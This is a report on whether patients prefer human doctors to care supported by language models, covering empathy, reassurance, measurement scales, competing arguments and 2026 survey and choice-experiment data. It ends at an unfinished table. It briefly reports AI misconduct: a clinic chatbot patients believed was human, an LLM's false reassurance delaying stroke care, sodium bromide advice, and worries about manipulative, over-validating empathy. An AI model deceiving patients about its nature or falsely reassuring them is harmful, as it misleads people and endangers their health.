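# Do Patients Prefer Human Doctors? Bedside Manner, Reassurance and Care Supported by Language Models

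## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to converse, explain and reason in ordinary language. Patients now ask these chatbots medical questions at home, and doctors use similar tools at work. People who discuss where this leads often predict that doctors will keep their role however good AI becomes, because patients want a human being, especially when they are frightened and need comfort.

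Doctors tend to make the case with a story. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026), who now directs a residency programme at the Johns Hopkins Hospital, recalls a clinic visit from early in medical school. A woman had abdominal pain and constipation, and Chida proudly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), a common, unpleasant but not dangerous disorder. The supervising doctor asked her the same questions, then noticed that she was looking at the ground and gently told her that she seemed worried. Her sister had just been diagnosed with stage 4 colon cancer. They talked for 15 minutes about the sister, future screening and why IBS was still the most likely explanation. The diagnosis hadn't changed, but by the end the woman's expression had cleared.

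In *As a family doc, I'm not ready to surrender*, McCormick (2026) responds to executives who predict the end of primary care by pointing to a full schedule, with the next in-person appointment three to four months away. The psychologist Anat Perry states the claim briefly in *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, an article from the British Friends of the Hebrew University (BFHU), saying that "people still want the human touch" in moments that call for deep emotional connection.

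All of this is plausible but hard to test as it stands. McCormick's diary shows that patients want an appointment on the terms now available, but not whether they would still wait three months for a person if something equally good could see them tonight.

### Four statements in one

The claim runs together at least four statements, and people often offer evidence for one as though it settled the rest:

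1. Patients say they prefer a human doctor.
2. Patients choose a human doctor even when the choice costs them something in accuracy, money or waiting time.
3. Human doctors comfort patients better than AI does.
4. A human doctor still adds something once an LLM does much of the thinking.

People's *stated preference* is what they say they want when asked. Their *revealed preference* is what they show they want by what they book, pay for or open on their phone. The two can differ even when people are honest. A man may sincerely tell a pollster that he wants his own doctor, then describe his rash to a chatbot at two in the morning because the surgery doesn't open until eight.

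In a *choice experiment*, respondents choose repeatedly between options whose descriptions vary. For example, one option might be a human doctor who is right 85 times in 100 and is available in three weeks, and the other an AI that is right 90 times in 100 and answers immediately. From enough of these choices, a statistician can estimate how much accuracy respondents would give up, or how many extra days they would wait, to see a human. The choices are hypothetical, but respondents have to trade one benefit against another, which ordinary surveys rarely require.

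Choosing a doctor is also different from finding the doctor comforting. A patient might pick a brusque surgeon over a kindly chatbot because the surgeon can operate and is accountable for the result. The psychology study *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* measured choice and comfort separately. Participants picked whether a caring response would come from a human or an AI, and the researchers also measured how the response made them feel.

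The value a doctor adds is even less closely tied to the other three. A doctor who doesn't comfort patients may still catch a model's mistake or feel a lump that the patient never mentioned, while a very comforting doctor may overrule a model that was right. So doctors could keep their role for reasons that have little to do with what patients want, or lose much of it while patients still tell pollsters they prefer humans.

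The hardest part of the claim to support is "however good AI becomes". While doctors are more accurate than AI, patients who prefer a human give up no accuracy. Once AI is more accurate, they do, and they give up more with each improvement. Stated preference is therefore the weakest support for the prediction, which holds only if people keep choosing humans despite the accuracy they would lose by forgoing future AI, or if doctors add enough that the loss never becomes large.

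### Doctor alone, doctor with a model, model alone

Surveys that ask whether patients prefer a human doctor often leave the alternative vague. The comparison may involve any of three kinds of care. In the first, a doctor works without an LLM. In *LLM-augmented care*, a human clinician uses an LLM for diagnosis, treatment choices, notes or messages and remains responsible for the patient's care. In *AI-alone care*, the patient deals with an AI and no clinician takes part in the encounter.

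Someone who tells a pollster "I don't want AI in my care" could be objecting to a chatbot that replaces the doctor or to software that types up the doctor's notes. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports comfort with AI on condition that human oversight remains, so its figure does not measure comfort with AI alone. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that people want their doctor to tell them about AI use, which is a question about care that already involves a doctor.

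Respondents often have to imagine the AI as well. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* (Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 empirical studies, of which thirteen dealt with AI as a concept, two with simulated decisions and six with tools that had been put into use. Respondents who have to imagine the AI will also imagine how involved a doctor would be, so two who give the same answer may have pictured quite different things.

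The categories also blur in real cases. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had been exchanging messages about refills and an appointment with Jennifer, a friendly clinic representative. When the patient arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. At least for those messages, she had been in AI-alone care while believing she was talking to a person.

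Campos's own case is harder to classify. His elderly father had a severe itchy rash, and the first dermatology appointment was months away. Campos gave several chatbots his father's records, blood results and photographs, built a treatment plan from their suggestions, and checked parts of it by email with medical professionals. By the day of the appointment, the rash had mostly gone. This was nearly AI-alone care, with clinicians playing a minor role. It is probably best to classify each encounter separately, so an evening with a chatbot counts as AI-alone care even if the patient sees a doctor the next morning.

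LLM-augmented care is already common in the United States. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked doctors in January and February which AI tools they used in their practice, and 72% named at least one, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%). Others were writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), drafting replies to patients' messages (19%) and helping with diagnosis (17%). Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment. Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture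 in physician workflows* (2026) reports that by November doctors' use of AI had surged over the year, even though many doubted the tools' accuracy.

*Can AI humanize medicine?* (Yousry, 2026) reports that millions of Americans turn to chatbots for medical advice. They research symptoms, try to understand test results and look into treatments. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) quotes the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy, who says they want relief from "the burden of uncertainty."

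For these reasons, a doctor who works without AI is an increasingly outdated point of comparison. "A doctor who uses AI" has also become a very broad description, since it covers doctors whose software fills in billing codes as well as those who ask a model what to prescribe.

### Bedside manner, empathy and reassurance

*Bedside manner* is a loosely defined term. *The Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, a study of mothers' experiences on wards for newborns, cites the Merriam-Webster definition, "the manner that a physician assumes toward patients", and acknowledges that the idea is vague. *Patients’ Perspectives on Bedside Manners in Physical Therapy in Saudi Arabia* uses it as an umbrella term for communication, respect, privacy, consent, reassurance and professional conduct, with empathy as one component. A workable short definition is how a clinician listens, explains, shows concern and treats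 the patient as a person. A text message can convey some of this, but it cannot provide the eye contact and touch that Campos and colleagues list among the things patients value.

Empathy itself has parts. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, separate three:

- *Cognitive empathy* is recognising and understanding what someone feels.
- *Affective empathy* is sharing the feeling, while still knowing whose feeling it is.
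- *Motivational empathy* is caring about the person's welfare and being ready to act on it. *Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 paper on psychological harm from chatbots, calls this empathic concern.

In Chida's story, the supervising doctor saw the woman's lowered eyes and understood that she was afraid, which is cognitive empathy. He stayed to talk for a quarter of an hour, which suggests motivational empathy. Only he could know whether he also felt some of her dread. Rubin and colleagues accept that AI has cognitive empathy but deny that it has the other two kinds. A patient who fills in a questionnaire, however, can report only how the doctor or chatbot came across.

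*Art and Science of Providing Reassurance* (Hutchinson, White-Manigault and Frank, 2026) defines *reassurance* as an interaction that aims to reduce a patient's fear, worry and doubt about what is causing the symptoms. It divides reassurance into affective and cognitive kinds. Cognitive reassurance has little to do with cognitive empathy, so to avoid confusion this report uses the terms *emotional reassurance*, which relieves worry through warmth and concern, and *informational reassurance*, which relieves it through explanation.

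Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, list what doctors do to give emotional and informational reassurance. Emotional reassurance includes showing care and confidence, responding to signs of distress, and making general remarks such as "I don't think you should worry". Informational reassurance includes explaining symptoms, explicitly ruling out serious disease, discussing what will probably happen next, and checking that the patient has understood. They also insist that reassurance succeeds only if the patient's behaviour, understanding or thoughts change.

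Sometimes only one kind of reassurance is available. Ramaswamy describes a patient with a suspicious mass in his bladder, waiting for a biopsy result. A chatbot could have listed the possibilities, including cancer, but it could not have told him which was true before the laboratory reported. Any comfort he got while waiting had to be mostly emotional.

There is also disagreement about how the two kinds fit together. Pincus and colleagues describe an earlier model, by the psychologists Coia and Morley, in which warm words work quickly but wear off quickly, and leave the patient less motivated to take in an explanation. The family doctors interviewed in *‘No need to worry’* hold nearly the opposite view, that patients have to feel safe before they can take in an explanation. These accounts differ about how patients will be doing weeks later, so measuring their mood as they leave the surgery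 cannot show which is right.

### How researchers put numbers on it

The best-known questionnaire is the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure, or CARE, which researchers at the universities of Glasgow and Edinburgh developed for family doctors. After the visit, the patient answers ten questions, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so totals run from 10 to 50. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, which applied the scale to human and automated interviewers, lists the questions. Six are about whether the doctor put the patient at ease, let them tell their story, listened, took an interest in the whole person, understood their concerns and showed compassion. The other four are about whether the doctor was positive, explained things clearly, helped the patient take control and agreed a plan with them. One patient's score is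 weak evidence about a doctor, and according to the official CARE Measure website, clinicians should collect at least 25 before they compare themselves with others.

CARE is closer to a measure of bedside manner, although it is called an empathy scale. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* reports that CARE's developers regard the first six questions as mainly affective and the last four as cognitive and behavioural. A doctor who scores 3 on each of the first six and 5 on each of the last four gets 18 + 20 = 38. A much warmer doctor who explains badly, scoring 5 on each of the first six and 2 on each of the last four, also gets 30 + 8 = 38. Finding out whether a patient took comfort from warmth or from a good explanation therefore requires the separate answers or a different instrument. *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* (Holt and Pincus, 2016) presents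 one for patients with low back pain. Its twelve questions are in four groups, with separate scores for gathering information, building a relationship, general reassuring remarks and informational reassurance.

In other methods, someone other than the patient rates the care. In *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy*, patients completed CARE, but a trained observer also scored video recordings of the consultations, and a second, more experienced observer scored a tenth of the recordings as a check. A much cheaper method is the single-item rating, in which someone reads a written reply to a patient and gives it one mark for empathy. Researchers can collect many of these ratings and vary the *source label*, meaning what they tell the reader about whether a human or an AI wrote the reply. But the reader is usually not the patient. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI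 as more compassionate than expert humans* is one such study, as its title shows. A third party can judge whether a message sounds kind, but is less able to judge whether it would have calmed a frightened person.

An actor who plays a scripted patient can bring exactly the same case to a doctor and to an AI system, so a difference in scores cannot come from one of them having had an easier patient. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* adapted CARE for actors who worked with medical students in Barcelona. The weakness of using actors is that they are not afraid of having cancer, and their health does not depend on what the doctor says.

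These methods produce scores on different scales, so researchers who want to pool the results usually convert each one into a *standardized mean difference* (SMD). This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If doctors averaged 40 on CARE, a chatbot averaged 44 and the standard deviation was 8, the SMD would be 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 in the chatbot's favour. A study in which strangers each read a single paragraph and scored it out of five could also produce an SMD of 0.5, and researchers pooling the two studies would treat the effects as equal in size.

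## Three views of what patients want from a doctor

Writers disagree about what patients go to a doctor for, and the answer determines which of these scores matters most. Some hold that human contact is part of care, so a machine can never provide all of it. Others accept that patients prefer a human but expect them to give up that preference once AI is more accurate, easier to reach or cheaper. The main American doctors' organisations hold that patients are best off with a doctor who uses AI, and many doctors add that the software will give doctors more time for patients. These views overlap. Chida, for example, defends human contact but also wants doctors to use AI as "a modern stethoscope".

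### Human contact as part of the care

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, by Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), makes the most ambitious argument, concluding that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both." They consider this a limit in principle that better design or more computing power would not remove. They apply it only to the care of patients, and see enormous potential for AI in diagnosis.

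Montemayor and his co-authors argue that empathy helps in a clinic because patients sense that the clinician is following their feelings as the conversation goes on. Patients often start with a hint, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to notice their anxiety. They are more likely to take their medicine if they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems worried when they describe something worrying. After a cancer diagnosis, patients who felt that the doctor was with them cope better and look for treatment and support more actively.

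Their next premise is that a doctor empathises by imagining how this situation feels to this patient, guided by the doctor's own emotional response. The doctor doesn't infer the patient's feelings by studying the patient's face and recalling having made a similar one. They take this point from Wittgenstein, who noticed that people don't consult evidence about themselves before saying "my head aches". They argue that an AI system can only infer, by representing a hypothetical patient and applying a rule to the data about the real one. In their view it also has no intention to help, so it can only give the patient the right reply by luck.

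They give two answers to the objection that a convincing imitation of empathy, which they call "empathy*", would be enough. If patients take it for real empathy, as some people with dementia might, someone has deceived them. If patients know it is an imitation, it may still be useful, much as a diary that answered back would be, but the research on the benefits of empathy was not about tools of that kind. They also worry that health systems short of money will label such software "empathy", and that patients will slowly stop expecting real empathy from staff.

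The "in principle" part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Montemayor and colleagues grant that the doctor needs no special inner feeling, and that the clinical benefits require the patient to *feel* empathised with. They say the patient gets this feeling by perceiving another mind's attention shift along with their own emotions. They may be right, but then experiments are needed to find out whether a chatbot can produce the same feeling in someone who knows it is a chatbot. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026), the plan for a review of this research, similarly argues that people who rule AI out because it can't feel are holding it to a stricter standard than they hold doctors to, since health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding.

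Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, reaches a similar conclusion, and Rubin and colleagues, including Perry, argue for it based on the effort empathy takes. Empathy is tiring ("hard work," as Perry put it in a talk described in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium*, 2026). People have a limited supply, often avoid using it, and tend to save it for those close to them. When someone empathizes with you, you learn that you matter to them. A chatbot's sympathy takes no effort and it would be just as warm to anyone else, so you learn nothing about your importance from its kind words.

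If Perry is right, a reader who doesn't know where a message came from can't judge what it is worth, however kind it sounds. But the argument applies better to friends than to doctors, because doctors give their attention partly because the job requires it, and they will give it to the next patient too. The argument is strongest when a doctor does more than the appointment requires, as Chida's supervisor did when he stayed to talk about the sister after he had settled on a diagnosis.

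*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, relies on something more basic than empathy: Hegel's idea of recognition, in which two people each acknowledge the other as a person. According to the article, patients can justifiably expect recognition in a clinical encounter, and without it honesty and respect for their autonomy have no basis. Even a tired doctor who feels very little could offer recognition. However, this is a claim about what patients are owed, which may differ from what they would choose.

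Chida argues that AI can reason from the information it receives but can't pick out what matters before anyone has recorded it. Great physicians "define the input" by noticing a second of hesitation, pits in a fingernail, or a heart sound that has changed since the last visit. If that's right, removing the human doctor would worsen the diagnosis as well as the patient's experience.

But a microphone can pick up hesitation too. In *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine*, Solomon (2026), a physician geneticist at the US National Institutes of Health, expects software that listens to consultations to learn to detect subtle problems, such as a patient's state of mind interfering with their medication. Chida's supervisor said, "When you care, you get a feel for it." This may well be how doctors learn to notice things, but it doesn't show that nothing else can. Chida's argument is stronger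 for the physical examination, where somebody still has to touch the patient.

### Being treated as an average, and having someone to answer for it

Patients may also distrust medical AI for a reason that has little to do with warmth. In 2019 the business-school researchers Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge called it *uniqueness neglect*, which NYU (2019) explains as the concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a patient's own characteristics and circumstances. A patient who considers himself an unusual case might assume that software gives the same answer to everyone in a category, and so expect it to get him wrong, however well it does on average.

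His assumption about software doesn't fit LLMs well. When Campos gave chatbots his father's records, they pointed to a possible link between the rash and his father's chronic kidney disease. Campos then had them translate the plan into Portuguese so that his father could take part in the decision. A dermatologist in a short appointment might have considered fewer details of the father's case.

The researchers who named the worry don't regard it as decisive either. Two critics asked whether patients reject AI outright or weigh its drawbacks against its advantages. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that patients weigh them. Psychologists call this a compensatory decision, because a strength such as accuracy or low cost can make up for a weakness elsewhere. In a noncompensatory decision, one failing rules an option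 out whatever else it offers. The prediction that patients will insist on a human "however good AI becomes" holds only if the decision is noncompensatory, or at least if patients value having a human doctor more than any likely gain in accuracy.

The argument from responsibility is that medical decisions can injure people, and an injured patient is entitled to an explanation from someone who can be held to account. This doesn't depend on whether doctors or AI systems are more accurate. Doctors answer for their decisions because of their role, and *Why care resists coding* (2026) argues that current AI systems have no such role. Some members of the public think similarly. One interviewee in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* doubted that a robot "would know how to take responsibility for this person".

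*Why care resists coding* objects mainly to AI that replaces contact between clinicians and patients. It objects much less to AI that supports a clinician who still interprets the results, explains them and takes responsibility for both. So the argument from responsibility gives patients a reason to want a doctor somewhere in the process, but it may justify keeping far fewer doctors than it seems to. Solomon imagines future geneticists as air traffic controllers, each managing many conversations between AI and patients without directly overseeing them. A thousand patients could then share one responsible doctor whom they never talk to. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a doctor who approves a thousand decisions without reading them isn't meaningfully responsible for them.

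### The economic version

Some economists expect demand for human service to protect jobs, and their argument needs very little about medicine in particular. Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, gives the fullest version:

1. AI makes standardised goods cheap, so people's money goes further and they are in effect richer.
2. Richer people don't simply buy more of everything. They shift towards goods with a high *income elasticity*, meaning that spending on them rises faster than income. If a family's income goes up by 10% and its spending on tutors by 15%, the elasticity is 1.5 and tutors take a larger share of the budget.
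3. Many of these goods are services that people value partly because a human provides them. Imas calls this the relational sector and includes nurses, therapists and teachers.
4. Spending and employment therefore move into the relational sector.

The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent more of their income on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, with changes in relative prices explaining the rest. In presenting this idea, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed "doctors who make house calls" among the things richer people seek out.

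*AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, adds examples of jobs that have survived the introduction of machines built to do them. Restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. The essay also concedes that quality or price can outweigh the human touch, as when recorded sound replaced the musicians who accompanied silent films.

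The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on Imas's essay, raises a more general problem. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, but the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. Imas claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, and allows that labour's overall share of income may fall.

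Even the modest claim is difficult to apply to doctors. Diners pay for the waiter because the service is part of the evening out. Patients mostly want to get better, and an insurer or a government often pays much of the bill. If they want company and attention from a human, a nurse could provide it for less. Tradeoffs (2026), a health policy news organisation, headlined an interview with a doctor "We can't afford all these humans". Rising incomes might support many doctors who make house calls to people who can pay, while most other patients see a doctor less often than they do now.

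### A preference that gives way

Solomon calls the idea that patients' preference for human doctors will hold AI back one of three myths about AI in genetics. He doesn't deny that patients have this preference, but he argues that AI is available at any hour and almost anywhere, is often free or very cheap, doesn't have to fit its advice into a short appointment, and usually needs no approval from an insurer. Given these advantages, he sees little future for a "Rockwellian vision of medicine", after Norman Rockwell, who painted kindly scenes of small-town American life.

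He compares this to self-driving cars, which he expects to take over even though many people say they don't want them. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because a car ride is one event, whereas a patient with a suspected genetic condition needs a referral, an examination, perhaps a brain scan, a test, a dispute with the insurer about the test, and conversations about the results and with relatives. Patients might be happy to let AI handle the referral and the insurer but want a human for the examination or treatment decisions. This seems more realistic than a single choice between doctor and machine, and it means someone could sincerely prefer a human doctor and still use one for only a small part of their care.

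Solomon separately argues that what patients prefer "may be moot", because the people who run and fund health care will find it hard to resist a system that needs far fewer clinicians. If so, patients' use of AI would reveal very little about what they wanted, since somebody else would have decided for them. Genetics may also be an unusually easy case for his view, since it has few specialists and few hands-on procedures.

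*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) addresses the part of the claim about comfort. It considers how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and leaves aside whether AI can really have empathy. People can be moved by a television character they know is fictional, so perhaps they can feel cared for by a program without believing that it cares. Human empathy also has well-known faults. People avoid empathising with strangers, tire of empathising, favour their own group, and sometimes treat others unfairly for the sake of the person they feel for. The four researchers saw none of these faults when they tried ChatGPT informally.

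They also point out that people often tell a machine more than they tell a person, because they worry less about being judged. Montemayor and colleagues, by contrast, say patients open up when they sense a human response. Both could be right. A man who drinks too much may be more candid with a chatbot, while the woman in Chida's story mentioned her sister only after someone noticed her expression.

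Inzlicht and colleagues also cite evidence that people become more open to advice from AI as they have good experiences with it, which is a reason to be cautious about the answers of people who have never tried it. Though they praise machine sympathy, they leave open Perry's question of whether people need to feel that someone made an effort for them. They also worry that tireless machine sympathy could make ordinary human sympathy seem meagre, that companies could use it to manipulate people, and that a program that validates everything might validate harmful behaviour.

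People who expect the preference to give way also object that defenders of human care compare AI with an ideal doctor, whom most patients don't have. Chida's supervisor had known his patient for a long time and could give her 15 minutes. According to Campos and colleagues, historians consider this picture of the family doctor out of date for much of the twentieth century. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* cites the argument that some professionals have a "touch" for what is hard to pin down in a patient and others don't, and that AI could make care depend less on which professional a patient happens to get.

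Chida largely concedes the point, saying that health systems push doctors to tick boxes and follow protocols, that some doctors no longer observe or connect with their patients, and that AI could "probably" replace those doctors in the coming decades. The physician John Lantos goes much further in a blog post about his own treatment. His doctors followed the evidence, offered him choices and left him feeling great, but he found chatbots better at understanding what was going on. If his experience is typical, he writes, doctors will become the technicians of medicine and AI "both the brains and the heart."

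Defenders have two reasonable replies. The first is that poor bedside manner is a reason to give doctors more time and better training. Chida wants medical schools to recruit and teach for curiosity and careful observation, and Montemayor and colleagues fear that people will come to accept less. The second is that a fair comparison must also use the AI that patients actually get. Campos and colleagues expect people who pay for premium models to receive more personal answers than people who use free ones. Solomon himself mentions a patient who was hospitalised after following AI advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide, and another whose stroke care was delayed because an LLM gave false reassurance. The second case is an especially strong reason not to treat reassurance as something to maximise.

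### A doctor with more time

Yousry reports that leading physicians at a summit for health journalists in October 2026 called for "blended intelligence". This is now close to the official position of American medicine. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, describes an August framework in which the American Medical Association insists that doctors stay central to patient care. In November the association's chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI would not be a substitute for doctors but that they would have to accept using it, according to Southwick (2026), in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*.

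Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." In the same week, the consultancy McKinsey claimed that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Two days after Kennedy spoke, six physicians' organisations issued a joint statement, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026). They use "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", which implies that AI assists a doctor. These organisations represent people whose jobs are at stake, so their agreement is not much evidence.

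The cardiologist Eric Topol argued in his 2019 book *Deep Medicine* that AI could give doctors more time for their patients, and *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) updates the argument. Visits have become so short, and record-keeping so demanding, that doctors look at the keyboard more than the patient, and patients take this for a lack of concern. AI can now write the notes, arrange tests and follow-up appointments, submit prescriptions, deal with insurers and do the billing. The doctor can then face the patient, examine them properly and let them talk, which Topol calls "the gift of time". He also expects AI to coach doctors, for instance by asking why they interrupted a patient after nine seconds.

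If this works, patients can have both a better diagnosis and a human doctor. It also partly answers the ideal-doctor objection, because it could make ordinary doctors more like the ideal one.

The time that software saves may not go to patients. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day for 20 minutes each, and software saves three minutes of typing per visit, or an hour a day. The doctor could spend three more minutes talking to each patient, or the clinic could cut visits to 17 minutes and fit in three more patients. Sparrow and Hatherley (2020), in *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, expect clinics to fit in more patients. For-profit providers earn more by treating more people, and public ones are under pressure to cut costs and widen access. Managers can also measure minutes per patient far more easily than they can measure care.

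Topol sees the danger and calls on clinicians to use their bargaining power to secure longer visits. Sparrow and Hatherley call this a hope rather than a prediction. American doctors failed to stop managed care in the 1990s or the damage done by electronic records in the 2000s, and they will be in an even weaker position if AI makes their skills redundant and monitors their performance. Electronic records are an uncomfortable precedent because managers demanded more data once computers made it easier to record. The doctor Tradeoffs interviewed says that most colleagues would never go back to paper but find electronic records surprisingly unhelpful for making care better, safer or cheaper.

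Part of Sparrow and Hatherley's case is out of date. In 2020 they thought extracting the meaning of a real consultation would remain very difficult for software, but Topol now describes AI note-taking as well on its way to being the norm. Their economic argument doesn't depend on that prediction. If anything, better software strengthens it by giving managers more time to reallocate. But they perhaps undervalue the extra appointments. McCormick's patients wait three to four months to be seen, and someone in that queue might reasonably prefer an appointment next week to one months later with three more minutes of conversation.

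Sparrow and Hatherley also doubt that a doctor who relies on AI will still seem caring. If a patient believes that the software is really deciding on the treatment, the doctor may care *about* the patient but is no longer caring *for* them. Doctors could prevent this by checking the software's conclusions, but that would take up time the software was supposed to save. Solomon, by contrast, argues that if a model does better alone than with a doctor using it, doctors using AI are a passing stage that regulators and insurers will prolong for a while.

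### The facts in dispute

Evidence can't settle everything here. Patients might be owed recognition by another person even if they would all rather have a chatbot. But most of the disagreement is about matters of fact:

- **Do patients still choose a human when it costs them accuracy, money or time?** Solomon expects most of the work to move to AI regardless.
- **How good is the bedside manner of the doctors whom patients actually see, and how do chatbots compare?** The ideal-doctor objection fails if most doctors resemble Chida's supervisor.
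- **Does comfort depend on believing that a person is behind the words?** Perry's argument requires that it does, at least when people want to feel that they matter to someone.
- **Does a clinician's warmth improve health, or only the experience of the visit?** Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather rest much of their case on better histories, better adherence and better coping.
- **Does a doctor with a model do better than the model alone, and do patients trust that doctor?** Topol's hopes depend on both, and on the saved minutes going to patients.

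## What patients say they prefer and what they choose

In four surveys published in 2026, the share of Americans who accept AI in their own medical care ranged from a quarter to more than half. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within a year. The pollsters described the AI differently, which probably explains much of the difference.

### How the wording changes the answer

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) asked the broadest question. Its January poll of 1,007 adults found 42% open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. The margin of error was 3.5 points. If the 2024 poll was about the same size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points, so the fall is probably real. Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes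 it to the usual hype cycle, in which people expect a new technology to solve everything and then learn what it can't do, and expects openness to rise again over the next two to five years.

In June the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults about the use of AI in their own care. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), respondents were reacting to the idea of a provider who "relied on AI" for these tasks.

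Gallup's result, published in November, seems to show the opposite. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, as long as a clinician could review and override them. Taken literally, Gallup's question gives the AI a larger role, because the AI makes the decisions. But "review and override" suggests a doctor who is still in charge, while "relied on" suggests one who has stopped thinking. Respondents may have cared more about the doctor's role than the AI's.

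The lowest figure comes from *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which reports that only one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. The other three results don't show a trend because the polls asked different questions. Acceptance was 42% in January, 30% in June and above 50% in November. Pew did repeat a question it had first asked in 2022, about whether AI would lead to better or worse health for patients. Opinion had barely changed in four years, with 37% now expecting better health and 36% worse.

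Gallup's survey also covered clinicians. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of patients who said they were. Doctors who expect patients to insist on a human may therefore be overestimating the resistance. The gap would be smaller, though, if the clinicians were picturing an AI that nobody checks.

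Pew also asked about eight tasks. For each, respondents could accept AI working alone, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. For translation, 26% accepted AI alone, 52% accepted it with human review, and 12% rejected it. About half or more would let AI analyse and explain scans and laboratory tests if a human reviewed the work. People were much less willing to let AI make a diagnosis on its own. They were least receptive to AI deciding insurance claims, with 46% rejecting it and 5% accepting it alone.

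The insurance answer fits the argument from responsibility better than the argument from empathy. Few people expect comfort from a claims department, so they probably don't object to AI there because they would miss human warmth. They presumably object because the decision can cost them a great deal and they want someone they can argue with.

People also worry that AI will harm their relationship with their doctor. In Pasquini's online edition of *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), 47% say AI will make that relationship worse and 10% say it will make it better. Evidently, many patients either haven't heard Topol's hope that software will give doctors more time for them or aren't convinced by it.

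Some of the discomfort may also be about control. Kikuchi reports that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. In the same June survey, the Pew Research Center found that 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say. A patient who dislikes the idea of a doctor relying on AI might have accepted it if the doctor had asked first.

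### Making people trade a clinician for a better AI

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment in which 3,000 American adults had to give something up if they wanted a human, which none of these polls required. The researchers asked each person to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a nearby medical facility, a staff member sends the patient to a booth that photographs the rash, and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis.

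Respondents then saw two versions of this visit side by side and picked the one they preferred. The researchers randomly varied six features of each visit: whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, what data its developers had trained it on, and whether each of three bodies had approved it. The three bodies were the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States; the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group; and the local hospital. Each respondent judged six pairs, or 12 visits, for a total of 36,000 visits.

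Because features were randomised, visits with a clinician had, on average, the same mix of good and bad AI, approvals and training data as visits without one. If respondents chose visits with a clinician more often, the clinician must be the reason. The difference between how often they chose visits with and without a feature is its *average marginal component effect*, which was 18.4 percentage points for a clinician. Respondents had to choose one visit from every pair, so the average visit was chosen half the time. This means they chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41%.

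Each effect is relative to a baseline:

| Feature of the visit | Baseline | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
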